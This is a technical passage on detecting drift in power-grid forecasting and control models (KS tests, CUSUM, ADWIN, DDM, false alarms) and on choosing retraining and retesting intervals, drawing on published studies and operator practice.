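A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. For a single input, such as temperature, engineers often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(z) be the share of values in a set that are at or below z. The test finds the largest gap between the old set and the new one, and signals a change if that gap is too wide:

d = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)| > √(−ln α / r)

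Here *r* is the number of values in each set, and a smaller α makes chance alarms rarer. With 30 daily values in each set and α = 0.005, the threshold is 0.42. If a fifth of the old days were hotter than 30 °C, that difference alone would trigger an alarm only if more than three-fifths of the new days were hotter than 30 °C. To check several inputs at once, engineers can measure how far new data lie from the old data, allowing for how the inputs normally vary together.

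Such tests flag many harmless changes. January temperatures hardly overlap with June's, so *d* is close to 1, but a model trained on whole years handles both months. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, gives examples from outside the power industry. On four datasets, including bank marketing and credit defaults, every input-based detector separated new data from old very well, although accuracy had fallen by less than about 4.8 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm.

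Input tests also miss concept drift. A test on weather and calendar inputs detects no change when new rooftop solar lowers the net load. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) states more generally that covariate shift is the only kind of shift one can identify without the true outcomes.

An input alarm is still a useful reason to look more closely. *MAGDiff* (2023) points out that even a shift that barely affects accuracy can be a symptom of wrong assumptions. If the first week of extreme cold falls outside the range of the training data, operators can add reserve on the morning of the alarm, before the model makes a measurable error.

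### Adding up small errors

A bias of 300 MW is hard to find in one day's error if errors of that size are normal. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, finds it by adding up the evidence from many days:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

The standardised error z_t is the day's error minus its normal average, divided by its normal standard deviation. The allowance *k* makes the sum shrink on ordinary days, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero, so a good month cannot hide a later decline.

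Suppose engineers track the forecast error at the morning peak, which normally averages zero with a standard deviation of 300 MW. New data centres then make the forecast 300 MW too low on average. The average z_t rises from 0 to 1, so with k = 0.5 the sum grows by about 0.5 a day and passes h = 5 after about ten days. The software company SigmaXL calculates that the alarm takes an average of 10.38 observations in this case, and that there is one false alarm every 465 observations on average when engineers also use a second sum to detect errors in the other direction.

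Engineers usually set *k* to half the shift they want to catch quickly, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a study of wireless networks, cites the classical result that the time between false alarms grows at least roughly as e^h, while the delay grows only in proportion to *h*. Raising *h* from 5 to 7 therefore adds about four days to the delay but cuts false alarms by a factor of about seven, to roughly one every nine years.

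A CUSUM also helps detect slow declines that operators overlook, such as a bias that grows by 3 MW a week. After a year the bias is about 150 MW, or half a standard deviation, and the average daily change in the sum is zero instead of negative. If the sum hasn't already passed the alarm threshold of 5, ordinary fluctuations then carry it past within about six weeks on average. The alarm should therefore come before the second year, when most of the extra hours of reserve shortfall would occur. The method works only if the reference stays fixed. If engineers recalculate the "normal" error every month from the latest data, the drift becomes part of the reference and the sum never grows.

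The sum above tracks signed errors, so it detects bias. A forecaster can also become more erratic without becoming biased, and detecting this requires a second sum that tracks absolute errors.

### Adaptive windowing

A CUSUM needs a reference and a guess at the size of the shift. Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, needs neither. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the user doesn't have to guess how quickly conditions change. It works as follows:

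1. Add the newest error to a window of past errors.
2. Cut the window into an older and a newer part, at every possible point in turn.
3. For each cut, compare the average errors of the two parts.
4. If any difference exceeds a threshold ε, signal a change and drop the older part.
5. Repeat until no cut exceeds its threshold, then wait for the next error.

For parts with n₀ and n₁ errors, the threshold is

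ε = √((2/m) σ² ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here σ² is the variance of the errors in the window, and δ′ is the accepted probability of a false alarm divided by the window's length. The threshold is high when either part of the window is short, since a few errors could differ by chance.

For example, suppose ADWIN's window holds 960 hourly errors on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an accepted false-alarm probability of 0.002. A change that began a day ago has to move the average error by 0.50 to cause an alarm, but one that began ten days ago has to move it by only 0.09. ADWIN therefore detects large changes quickly and smaller ones later. While it detects no change, the window keeps growing, which makes the method more sensitive.

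The formula assumes errors between 0 and 1. Its second term does not change with the unit, so if engineers feed in raw errors, the same model will cause more alarms when errors are measured in kilowatts than in megawatts. The standard method also signals a change when errors fall. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, argue that only a decline in performance should raise an alarm, because an improvement gives the operator nothing to fix.

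An older alternative, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), counts how often the model is wrong. For a forecast, "wrong" means an error above some cut-off. The method remembers the point at which the error rate *p* plus its standard deviation *s* was lowest, and signals drift when

p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min

If the lowest error rate so far was 5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the detector raises an alarm when the current error rate plus its standard deviation reaches 8%.

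### Where false alarms come from

False alarms do harm even if nobody acts on them. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms cause unnecessary model updates and reduce trust in the system. Control-room staff who have checked several false alarms may not check the next alarm.

Seasonal changes in forecast error can cause false alarms. Suppose a forecaster's absolute error normally averages 200 MW in May and 350 MW in January, and varies by 150 MW from day to day. A CUSUM calibrated in May will gain about 0.5 a day in January and raise an alarm in ten days, although the model is no worse than it was last January. Calculating z_t from the normal average and spread for that season corrects this, but requires at least a full year of recorded errors.

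Autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's error to resemble the previous day's, is harder to remove. A heatwave can push the forecast in the same direction for a week, and a CUSUM adds up each day's error as if it were independent evidence. If the correlation between errors is 0.5 from one day to the next and halves with each further day, the standard deviation of a long-run average is about 1.7 times what it would be with independent errors.

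Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, simulated strongly persistent forecast errors with no drift. A detector that treated each day as independent raised a false alarm after 75 days on average, while one that allowed for persistence ran for more than 1,800 days. The second detector predicts each day's error from earlier errors and monitors only the part it could not predict.

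This protection makes detection slower because the predictions begin to incorporate the shift. Nikseresht calculated the delay for a detector that averages at most one false alarm every five years. A shift of one standard deviation takes about 16 days to detect if errors are independent, 67 days with moderate persistence, like that estimated for PJM, and 350 days with strong persistence. A shift twice as large takes 4, 8 and 14 days, respectively. The CUSUM's ten-day figure is therefore a best case for real load errors.

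Engineers can also hide the problem by setting the alarm threshold on shuffled data, because shuffling destroys the autocorrelation. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) tested thresholds set this way on two real datasets in their natural order. The thresholds should have given a false alarm in 5% of runs, but gave one in 68% to 99%. Recalibrating on data in natural order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then found almost none of the errors the researchers had introduced.

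Another cause is repeated testing. If engineers run an independent test every day at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm within a month is 79%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for continuous monitoring. It raises an alarm when

L_t > U + tolerance

where U is an upper confidence bound on the model's error before deployment, and L_t is a lower bound on its error since then. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level however often engineers look. The test ignores changes smaller than the tolerance, and it still works if the true outcomes arrive late or in batches. But it assumes independent errors, which load forecasts don't have. In its basic form it also averages over the whole period since deployment, so two good years would dilute a bad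 month.

### Faulty sensors

A faulty sensor can look like drift because both make the model's output worse. Retraining is the wrong response to a faulty sensor, since it would teach the model to rely on bad readings. In simulations by Hu and colleagues, even a hand-written control rule, which had no training to go out of date, kept the grid running for much less time on an uncorrected load forecast than on corrected data.

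Timing errors can do similar damage. Phasor measurement units, which take 30 to 60 readings a second, rely on GPS clocks to compare voltages across a grid. In *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*, El Mrabet and Ranganathan (2026) describe an experiment in which false GPS signals shifted these clocks by microseconds, which was enough to break the accuracy standard and could lead to unnecessary control actions. They also warn that an attacker who knows the network can alter several readings consistently, so that the usual check for bad data misses the changes.

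Before concluding that the model has drifted, engineers can compare a suspect reading with those from neighbouring sensors and with the state estimator's result, then rerun the model on corrected inputs. If the model's error disappears, they should repair the sensor and leave the model unchanged.

### What detectors have found in energy data

Nikseresht's load forecasts give some of the best evidence from real grid data, although the test replayed past years with observed temperatures. In PJM's territory, the detector raised an alarm on 5 April 2020 and dated the fall in demand to 9 March, 27 days earlier. It estimated the fall at 3.89 GW, about 4% of average load. It raised another alarm on 22 June and dated the recovery to 2 June.

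In New England it raised 11 alarms over nine years, and 8 of them dated a change to within days of a documented event. These eight came in pairs around major storms, one for the loss of demand and one for the recovery. The other three may have been false, or may reflect undocumented changes. A storm is not drift in the usual sense, and a model refitted to two days of power cuts would be worse afterwards, so someone has to find the cause of an alarm before deciding what to do.

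Drift detection hardly changed the accuracy of the forecasts. The average error for PJM was 2.13% with the detector and 2.12% without it, because the forecasting method already corrected itself using the previous two weeks' errors. Nikseresht concludes that the alarms are valuable for showing operators when demand has shifted and by how much.

An error-based detector can also miss drift when the model corrects itself. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) tested an adaptive model on an electricity dataset in which an earlier study had reported several abrupt drifts. The model's error rate settled at about 0.146 and did not jump at those drifts. Engineers should also monitor the size of such a model's corrections, since steadily growing corrections mean that the original model is becoming more outdated.

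There are also smaller-scale examples from buildings. Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Machine Learning Models for Complex Building Energy Load Predictions*, forecast a German daycare centre's electricity use an hour ahead. The centre closed on 16 March 2020, and the Drift Detection Method (DDM) signalled drift three days later. The detection may have been fast partly by luck, because larger errors had already triggered DDM's lower warning level the week before.

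DDM caught the closure in three days, but the year's forecasts did not improve. Each alarm triggered retraining, mostly on little more than a week of data, and the average error was 0.503 kW, compared with 0.479 kW for a model that was never updated. ADWIN did slightly better, at 0.436 kW, but the team had chosen its sensitivity using results from the same year. On a growing district heating network in Munich, where demand was moving beyond anything in the training data, both methods reduced the average error, from 124 kW to 97 kW with DDM and 90 kW with ADWIN.

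In Munich, ADWIN signalled drift twice within two weeks in the winter of 2021. The second alarm probably came because the model had just been retrained on too little data and performed poorly in its first days. Iovine and colleagues call an alarm that soon follows a correct one "repeated" rather than "false". But if every alarm triggers retraining, repeated alarms can lead to one weak model being replaced with another.

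### The study of 35 devices

In a later, larger study, *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption*, Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues (2025) used two years of data from 35 heating and ventilation devices in 14 non-residential buildings in Aachen. They trained models on 2021 data to forecast temperatures and valve positions 24 hours ahead, then ran them on 2022 data. For each device, they ran three types of model with each of four drift detectors and once without any, making 525 simulations in total.

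After an alarm, the team trained a new model from scratch on the data since the previous alarm, with a minimum of 28 days. Apart from ADWIN and DDM, they tested EDDM, a variant that tracks the time between errors, and KSWIN, which here applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to daily errors. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the model without updates, as a range over the three types of model:

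| Devices | ADWIN | DDM | EDDM | KSWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 air handling units | +14% to +26% | −11% to +12% | −75% to −55% | +7% to +10% |
| 12 boilers | −27% to +6% | −23% to +8% | −37% to −3% | −31% to −4% |
| 6 heat exchangers | +28% to +35% | +27% to +35% | +16% to +36% | +9% to +31% |

Updating helped every combination on the heat exchangers and harmed most of those on the boilers, whose original models were already accurate. For both, the number of retrainings had no clear relation to accuracy. The team infers that when drift is detected matters more than how often a model is retrained.

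That is plausible, but the study did not measure timing. It does not report detection delays or false alarms, and nobody knows when the devices actually changed. Each alarm also determined both when to retrain and which data to use. Replacing a boiler model trained on a full year of data with one trained on a single month could reduce accuracy, however well timed the alarm. For air handling units, accuracy did vary with the number of retrainings.

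Results for a detector don't carry over easily from one model to another. In one test by Iovine and colleagues, DDM raised a false alarm about once every 238,000 observations when it monitored one type of classifier, and once every 1,400 when it monitored another on the same data. Across ten detectors and 16 datasets, gradual drift was generally harder to detect than sudden drift. This is a problem for power grids, where much of the drift is gradual.

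Combining detectors may reveal drift sooner. In supply-chain forecasting, *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that error monitoring took 12 days to confirm drift, while statistical tests took 6 but raised more false alarms. An ensemble that required several detectors to agree took 4.2 days and found 97.8% of the drifts. Waiting for agreement normally slows detection, so the ensemble may have been faster because each detector was set to be more sensitive. It still triggered about one unnecessary retraining a month, which is a small burden for a warehouse but a large one for a grid operator if every new controller needs weeks of testing.

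### Judging control actions

Although no meter records the right action, engineers can calculate a substitute. They take the recorded grid state, let a conventional optimiser solve the same case without time pressure, and record the gap:

gap = cost of the policy's action − cost of the optimiser's action

Some gap between the policy's results and the optimiser's is normal. The gap was $62 for the battery policy Gao and colleagues tested on the smaller network, before any change to the grid. Engineers can run a CUSUM on the gap to check whether it is growing. They should first divide it by the possible savings, because otherwise a month of volatile prices would look like drift. The optimiser should receive only the information the policy had at the time, or part of the gap will come from hindsight.

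A simulator can also test whether the policy's action left the grid secure. Engineers replay the case with that action and check every N-1 contingency. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of grid-control tasks, developed with system operators and using software from the French operator RTE. It is designed to compare learning methods, but an operator could monitor a policy in a similar way with its own network model. Both the optimiser and the simulator depend on that model, so if it lacks a new power line, the policy and the check may both be wrong.

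Engineers can detect that mistake by measuring the effect of each action, which they can do even when they can't observe which action is best. In the earlier voltage-policy example, each reactor lowered the voltage by 2 kV in training, and the swings grew once the true effect exceeded 4 kV. If the measured effect, averaged over many switching actions, has reached 3 kV, engineers have a clear warning while the policy can still settle.

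Another signal is how often safety limits override the policy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) combines a learned policy with a safety shield that checks actions at runtime. If a shield normally blocks 20 of 1,000 actions a week, and the actions are independent, chance alone would very rarely produce 40 blocks. A stressful week on the grid may also explain the increase, so engineers should compare the count with past weeks of similar loading. A low count is only weak evidence that the policy has not drifted, because a shield does not block actions that are safe but wasteful. Engineers should also record how close each voltage comes to its limit, since that margin can shrink for months before the first override.

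Finally, engineers can train several policies on the same data from different random starting points and measure how often they disagree. Such policies tend to agree in familiar states and differ in states the training data did not cover. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* refines this idea with classifiers trained to disagree on new data, and reports good results from as few as ten new examples. But disagreement mainly detects unfamiliar inputs, so after concept drift all the policies may still choose the same outdated action.

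### Local faults and rare events

A system-wide average can hide a local failure. Nikseresht's forecasts for eight New England zones had an average error of 2.30%, with zone errors ranging from 1.87% in New Hampshire to 3.31% in Vermont. If 50 substations each have an error of 2% and the error at one triples to 6%, the average rises only to 2.08%.

Monitoring each substation separately solves this but increases the number of false alarms. If each CUSUM gives one every 465 days, 50 of them give one about every nine days. Raising *h* from 5 to about 9 restores the original rate for the whole group. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation then grows from 10 days to about 18, which is acceptable for most forecasts.

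Drift is harder to detect on rare events because there are too few of them to score the model reliably. If a security classifier correctly flags all ten dangerous states in a year, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Engineers can simulate more stressed states on the current network model and test the frozen classifier on them.

Engineers can also check the states that the classifier labels secure. In the example of three parallel lines, a real failure would have exposed the classifier's missed alarms only about once in 16 years. If they ran a full contingency analysis on one randomly chosen "secure" hour each day, they would have a 62.5% chance of finding a missed alarm on the first day of maintenance, and an 86% chance of finding one by the end of the second.

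## How often should a grid model be retrained?

If engineers retrain a model too rarely, the grid runs on outdated forecasts or control rules. But each update takes staff time and can introduce a new fault, and updates that come too often hardly improve the model. The best interval depends on how fast the harm from an ageing model grows and on how much work and risk each update involves, including retesting.

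### A rule for the interval

Suppose an outdated model costs nothing extra on the day it is trained, and that this cost then rises by *a* dollars per day with each day that passes. After *T* days it has reached *aT* per day, so it averages *aT*/2 over the interval. One update with its retest costs *c*, which adds *c*/*T* per day. The average daily cost is therefore

c/T + aT/2

A longer interval lowers the cost of updates and raises the cost of staleness. The sum is lowest where the two terms are equal:

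T* = √(2c/a)

If each update costs $40,000 (c) and the daily cost of staleness grows by $200 every day (a), the best interval is 20 days. The operator then pays an average of $2,000 a day for updates and $2,000 a day for staleness. If drift is four times as fast, the best interval halves to 10 days and the total cost doubles to $8,000 a day.

These figures are invented but plausible. If each megawatt of forecast bias adds $5 an hour to balancing costs, then *a* = $200 means the bias grows by 1.7 MW a day. The bias in the earlier reserve example grew by about 3 MW a week, so the rule gives a retraining interval of about 40 days. Engineers can estimate *a* for a real model by running old versions on later data and plotting the extra cost against each version's age.

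The estimate doesn't have to be precise. In the 20-day example, an interval of 10 or 40 days raises the average cost by only 25%, and a monthly schedule raises it by 8%. But daily retraining would cost more than $40,000 a day. It is the best choice only if an update costs $100 or less, which in practice requires software to do both the retraining and the checking.

For other kinds of forecast too, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) finds that models trained on many series at once often stay accurate over a wide range of retraining intervals. It cites earlier work in which less frequent retraining cut computing costs by up to 75%. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) puts the best interval at 3 to 4 weeks for one set of retail data and 8 to 10 weeks for another. For forecasts that include a range of uncertainty,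 the best intervals were shorter, at about 2 and 4 weeks. Retail results may not carry over to power grids, but the shorter intervals are a reason to update reserve-setting models more often than models that give a single load forecast.

### Where the rule fails

The rule applies only when costs grow steadily, so it doesn't cover sudden changes. At $5 an hour per megawatt, a forecast that leaves out a new 500 MW data centre costs $60,000 on the first day, more than an update. Leaving out a 30 MW factory costs $3,600 a day, so waiting ten days for the next update costs slightly less than an extra one.

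When a new data centre connects, operators do better to add its expected load to the forecast by hand at first and retrain the forecaster after a few weeks. Retraining on the day it connects would achieve nothing, because the training data do not yet include it. Engineers can retrain a security classifier or control policy before a new line or load connects, because they can simulate the change in advance.

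Seasons cause a different error. A forecasting model trained in spring may do worse each week as summer approaches, then recover in autumn without any update. Engineers who measured *a* from April to July would mistake part of this seasonal pattern for drift and retrain too often. They can avoid this by comparing old and new versions of the model on the same days.

Rare, expensive errors are harder to account for when deciding how often to retrain, because quiet periods provide almost no data on them. PJM's error in forecasting hourly peaks was only 1.17% in November 2025, but its errors were relatively high during a winter storm in late January, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error* page. PJM overestimated the load during that storm, which wastes money. An underestimate of the same size could leave the grid short of reserve.

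The risk of a shortfall also grows faster than the forecast error. If the daily cost of staleness grows with the square of the model's age, as *bt*², and each retraining costs *c*, then retraining every *T* days has an average daily cost of *c*/*T* + *bT*²/3. The best interval is the cube root of 3*c*/(2*b*). Doubling that interval raises the average cost by 67% and halving it raises the cost by 42%, so it is safer to retrain too early than too late. Under the simpler rule, both mistakes cost the same.

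The retest may take longer than the best retraining interval. If it takes 30 days, every model enters service with data that are already 30 days old. Each day of age adds $200 to the daily cost, so the delay adds $6,000 a day however often the operator retrains. This is more than the $4,000 a day that the rule was meant to minimise. If the team can test only one model at a time, it also cannot update more often than every 30 days. Cutting the test to 20 days would save at least $2,000 a day, more than the operator would save by choosing a better interval.

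### Scheduled, triggered and continuous updating

Scheduled retraining is easy to staff because everyone knows the date, but it retrains the model unnecessarily in quiet periods and can come weeks after a sudden change. Triggered retraining can respond sooner if the detector works, but Walter and colleagues note that alarms and dashboards help only to the extent that staff are available to deal with the problem. Continuous updating adjusts the model a little after each new observation, as the Kalman filters did in France during the 2020 lockdown.

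Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the choice as a series of decisions under uncertainty. At each date, the operator either pays to retrain or keeps the old model and accepts its errors. If *e* is the cost of one error and *N* the number of predictions per period, the total cost is proportional to

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods), where α = c/(eN)

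For example, suppose an update costs $40,000, each wrong prediction costs $20, and the model makes 1,000 predictions a week. Then α is 2, and an update pays for itself if it cuts the error rate by 10 percentage points for 20 weeks. If no update could cut the error rate by more than 10 points, retraining could save at most $104,000 a year, which is less than the $120,000 cost of three updates. The model should then be updated at most twice a year. Regol and colleagues derive such limits from bounds on the model's performance.

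Their method forecasts how accurate the current model will be at later dates, and how accurate models trained at those dates would be. It bases these forecasts on perhaps 10 to 20 past models, using each model's training date, its age and a measure of how much the inputs have shifted. It then uses the predicted range of outcomes to decide when to retrain. The team reports that this beat existing methods on seven datasets, five real and two synthetic. Drift detectors did badly when retraining was expensive, because they triggered it far too often.

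The method was also robust to poor forecasts of performance. When the team deliberately made the forecasting component worse, total cost rose by less than 4% on five of the six datasets in that test and by 9% on the other. All seven tasks were classification tasks, with data ranging from images of wild animals to a dataset named "electricity". None tested load forecasting or grid control, so the results support this way of framing the retraining decision more than any particular interval for a grid.

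Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared simpler strategies in 3,933 simulated runs. Each strategy could retrain a model 5, 10 or 20 times over a stream of data, and each new model entered service only after a delay. One strategy retrained at fixed intervals, one when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and one when the ADWIN detector signalled a change. In the synthetic streams of 10,000 observations, the drift began halfway through. For a model that stayed frozen between retrainings, average accuracy after that point was:

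| Strategy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrained | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining at fixed intervals clearly outperformed triggered retraining under abrupt and gradual drift, the changes that detectors are meant to catch. The error threshold often reacted to noise and used up its retrainings early. When delays were short, it used all of them before the drift began. ADWIN retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its allowed retrainings under gradual drift. Under recurring drift, the triggered strategies did slightly better than fixed intervals, but the difference could be due to chance.

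Delays unexpectedly reduced both scheduled updates and false alarms. With 20 retrainings planned 500 steps apart and a delay of 520 steps, each update was still in progress when the next was due, so every other update was skipped and only about 10 took place. Under abrupt drift, the long delay raised the error threshold's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7% by blocking many early false alarms. A grid operator could get the same benefit by setting a minimum gap between triggered updates, with an exception for known changes to the grid.

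When the model also learned a little from every observation, the choice of retraining strategy hardly mattered. On the synthetic data, average accuracy was between 77.1% and 77.4% for all four strategies, including no retraining. Dasari concludes that teams should invest in continuous updating before better retraining triggers.

That advice depends on how much weight the updates give to new data. In France, the Kalman filter with constant coefficients also learned from every observation, yet it did almost as badly as the fixed model in the first month of lockdown. Dasari's experiments used a simple linear model and assumed that the right answer arrives immediately after each prediction, which is nearly true of load forecasts but not of control actions. The real data in those experiments came from network intrusions and consumer loans. Dasari also considered a wind-farm dataset, but it had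 too few well-separated periods for the comparison.

### When fewer updates are enough

Dasari tested how best to use a fixed number of retrainings. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a detector could reduce the number of retrainings at the Dutch bank ING. It used nine months of processor and memory data from eight servers, 16 series in all. The bank's model forecasts the next two weeks, and ING retrains it monthly because weekly updates would need too much computing and validation.

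The team compared this schedule with retraining triggered by a detector that looked for changes in the data themselves, such as in their variance. If the detector signalled a change, they retrained the model at the end of the week, so that a data scientist would be available to check the result. This cut the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. The forecast error fell for seven series, rose for eight and stayed the same for one. The changes ranged from a 6.67% decrease to a 19.2% increase, with an average increase of just under 1%.

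Much of the harm came from a single server whose load changed often and briefly. After each alarm the detector paused to collect new reference data, and during one of these pauses it missed a large change. An earlier alarm had led to retraining before enough data on the new pattern were available. Without that server's two series, the models retrained after alarms would have been slightly more accurate on average than those retrained monthly. The team suggests a mixed system that retrains at fixed intervals for series that change often and after alarms for the rest.

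The results of triggered retraining depend heavily on the detector. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, a related study of failures in disks and computing jobs, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) found that one detector never fired on data from Alibaba, and the model scored at least 4% lower than retrained models. On data from Google, two other detectors fired so often that retraining used more energy than a fixed schedule. With the best detector for each dataset, triggered retraining saved between 7% and about 40% of the energy.

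There is less evidence from energy systems, but it also favours frequent small corrections. In a master's thesis on district heating in the Danish town of Ringkøbing, Mielck (2023) simulated network growth by adding the demand of buildings from another town. A fixed linear model's forecasts got worse as more buildings joined. Daily retraining and continuous updating both worked for every size of expansion. Giving the fixed model recent heat demand as an input also made it more robust, much as yesterday's load helps an electricity forecast account for a new data centre.

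These results favour correcting forecasts continuously and retraining fully on a schedule, with extra updates after known changes. In Dasari's strategies, alarms triggered retraining without any check of their cause, so every false alarm led to an unnecessary update.

### How much history to use

Each time engineers retrain a model, they must also choose how far back the training data should go. Using only recent data lets the model adapt quickly, but it leaves few examples, so the model can fit random variation instead of real patterns. Including older data averages out the noise and adds rare events, but some of that data no longer matches the current grid.

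The simplest case is a model that estimates a load level as the average of the last *W* days. If the level drifts by *d* per day, the average lags behind by about *dW*/2. If independent daily noise has a standard deviation σ, the average also has a random error of σ/√W. The combined squared error is

(dW/2)² + σ²/W

which is lowest when W is the cube root of 2σ²/d². With the familiar values of 300 MW for the noise and 3 MW a week for the drift, the best window is about 100 days:

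| Window | Lag | Random error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2 MW | 95 MW | 95 MW |
| 100 days | 21 MW | 30 MW | 37 MW |
| 365 days | 78 MW | 16 MW | 80 MW |

If the load drifts four times as fast, the best window shrinks to about 40 days. But even the 100-day window could be dangerous for a forecasting model that has to learn how demand responds to temperature, because a window that ends in November contains no severe cold.

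Engineers can therefore fit a model's response to weather and holidays on several years of data and correct the overall level of predicted demand using the last few weeks. They can also give recent days more weight while keeping every severe storm in the training set. Demand data from old storms still needs correcting because more homes now have heat pumps. Adding the estimated extra demand to that data is better than deleting the only examples of extreme cold.

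Experiments in other fields have found small differences in accuracy between short and long training windows. In the study of disk and job failures, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared training on all past data with training on a fixed-length window. Accuracy was the same on one dataset, 1% higher with the shorter window on another, and up to 1.5% higher with the full history on the third, which covered only 29 days. Training on the shorter window used almost 25% less energy when retraining followed a fixed schedule. These experiments did not test models on events that happen once in five years, which are the main reason for a grid operator to keep old data.

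Sometimes recent data should be left out of retraining. PJM tried to stop its near-term forecasting algorithm from learning from the pandemic, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Staff Ponder Pandemic Effect on Load Forecast*. This keeps the model from treating a temporary shock as normal, but the French results show the drawback of not adapting while the shock lasts. An operator can avoid both problems by leaving the model unchanged and adding a temporary correction to its output. When demand recovers, the operator removes the correction and marks the unusual months so that later training runs can exclude them.

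### What operators do

Grid operators rarely publish how often they retrain their models. ERCOT is an exception. At the start of every day it retrains its battery and large-load forecasters on the previous 240 hours, or ten days, of data. ERCOT gives these average errors for a typical week:

| Forecast | Whole week | Morning hours | Evening hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge held in batteries | 6.23% | 6.35% | 4.32% |
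| Demand of large flexible loads | 6.62% | 4.83% | 16.01% |

The error for large loads averaged 185 MW over the week but 449 MW between 4 and 7 pm. All three percentages for these loads imply the same base of about 2,800 MW. If the loads use less power than that during those hours, the error exceeds 16% of their actual demand.

ERCOT does not explain the evening errors, but the short training window may contribute. If high prices make these loads shut down on one evening in 20, a ten-day window has a 60% chance of containing no example, compared with about 1% for a 90-day window. Daily retraining doesn't solve this, because each new model learns from almost the same ten days as the one before. ERCOT could test this explanation by keeping the daily schedule and adding past evenings with high prices to the training data.

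ERCOT calculates its need for reserves and other support services only once a year, and acknowledges that the result could sometimes be too low. It lists machine learning as a possible way to forecast these needs closer to real time.

Other operators write more about continuously correcting forecasts than about retraining models. PJM (2023) combines 15 load models with weather forecasts from three vendors, and adjusts each vendor's weight according to its performance. Dispatchers also change the load forecast during their shifts. The combined forecast can therefore adapt even while the individual models stay the same, although anything all the models omit, such as new data centres, will still be missing from them.

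MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, feeds live and historical data to a neural network and a linear regression, and its staff can adjust the result by hand. Its forecasting team must also monitor the system, resolve problems and report on accuracy. In a separate presentation, MISO lists using machine learning to estimate uncertainty when setting reserve, combining several forecasts and switching between vendors. Changing vendors replaces the whole model, so it calls for at least as much testing as retraining does.

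Researchers who forecast grid loads often retrain their models monthly. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trains new models every month on two of its three datasets to allow for possible concept drift. It keeps the latest month for validation and trains on all earlier data. This is a sound way to compare models, but the newest training data are already a month old when a model is first used and two months old when it is replaced. An operator could use the validation month to choose the settings and then train the final model on all the data, including that month.

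### How often to retest

Retesting is cheaper than retraining and can't make the model worse, so it should usually happen more often. The formula for the interval applies here too, with different inputs. Suppose harmful changes occur at random, λ times a day on average, and each costs *s* dollars a day until a test reveals it. If a test costs *q*, the best interval between tests is

R* = √(2q/(λs))

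With two harmful changes a year, a loss of $10,000 a day and an automated test that costs $2,000, the best interval between tests is about 8.5 days. If the test costs $40,000, the best interval is 38 days. An operator can therefore justify testing a control policy every week even if it expects to retrain only once a year.

The test also needs a suitable threshold for retraining. PJM aims to keep its short-term forecasts within 3% of actual demand, according to PJM's *Load Forecasting*. That target is reasonable for daily work but would be a poor trigger for retraining. In the earlier reserve example, the average error stayed within 3% while the hours of shortfall rose about fiftyfold. A better trigger compares the model's errors with its past errors in the same season and counts large underestimates separately.

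### A schedule by function

The following schedule is a starting point for an operator that has not yet measured its own costs:

| Function | Retraining | Routine retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of batteries and flexible loads | Daily, automatic | Daily against the previous model; monthly on past price spikes |
| Forecast of system net load | Daily correction; full retraining monthly | At every full retraining, and before summer and winter |
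| Uncertainty estimate for reserve | Monthly | Weekly check of how often errors exceed the estimate |
| Security classifier | Before network changes, and at least twice a year | Daily sample of "secure" states; every new topology |
| Control policy | When a retest fails, or before a major network change | Weekly in simulation; full test every three months |

Correcting net-load forecasts daily has the best support, because adaptive models roughly halved the error on real electricity data almost a year after the first lockdowns. Daily retraining for batteries and flexible loads is based on ERCOT's practice, which shows that the schedule is workable but not that it is better than a weekly one. The monthly interval for full retraining is a judgement, but it agrees with the formula, and a moderate error in the interval does little harm.

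For the reserve estimate, the only evidence that uncertainty needs more frequent updates comes from retail, so the weekly check matters more than the exact retraining date. The intervals for security classifiers and control policies are also judgements. In simulations, some policies still work during outages that were absent from their training, while others do worse after a few connections move. This is a reason to test policies after each change rather than retrain them on a fixed schedule. The daily sample for the classifier follows from the earlier three-line example.

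Known events should override these dates:

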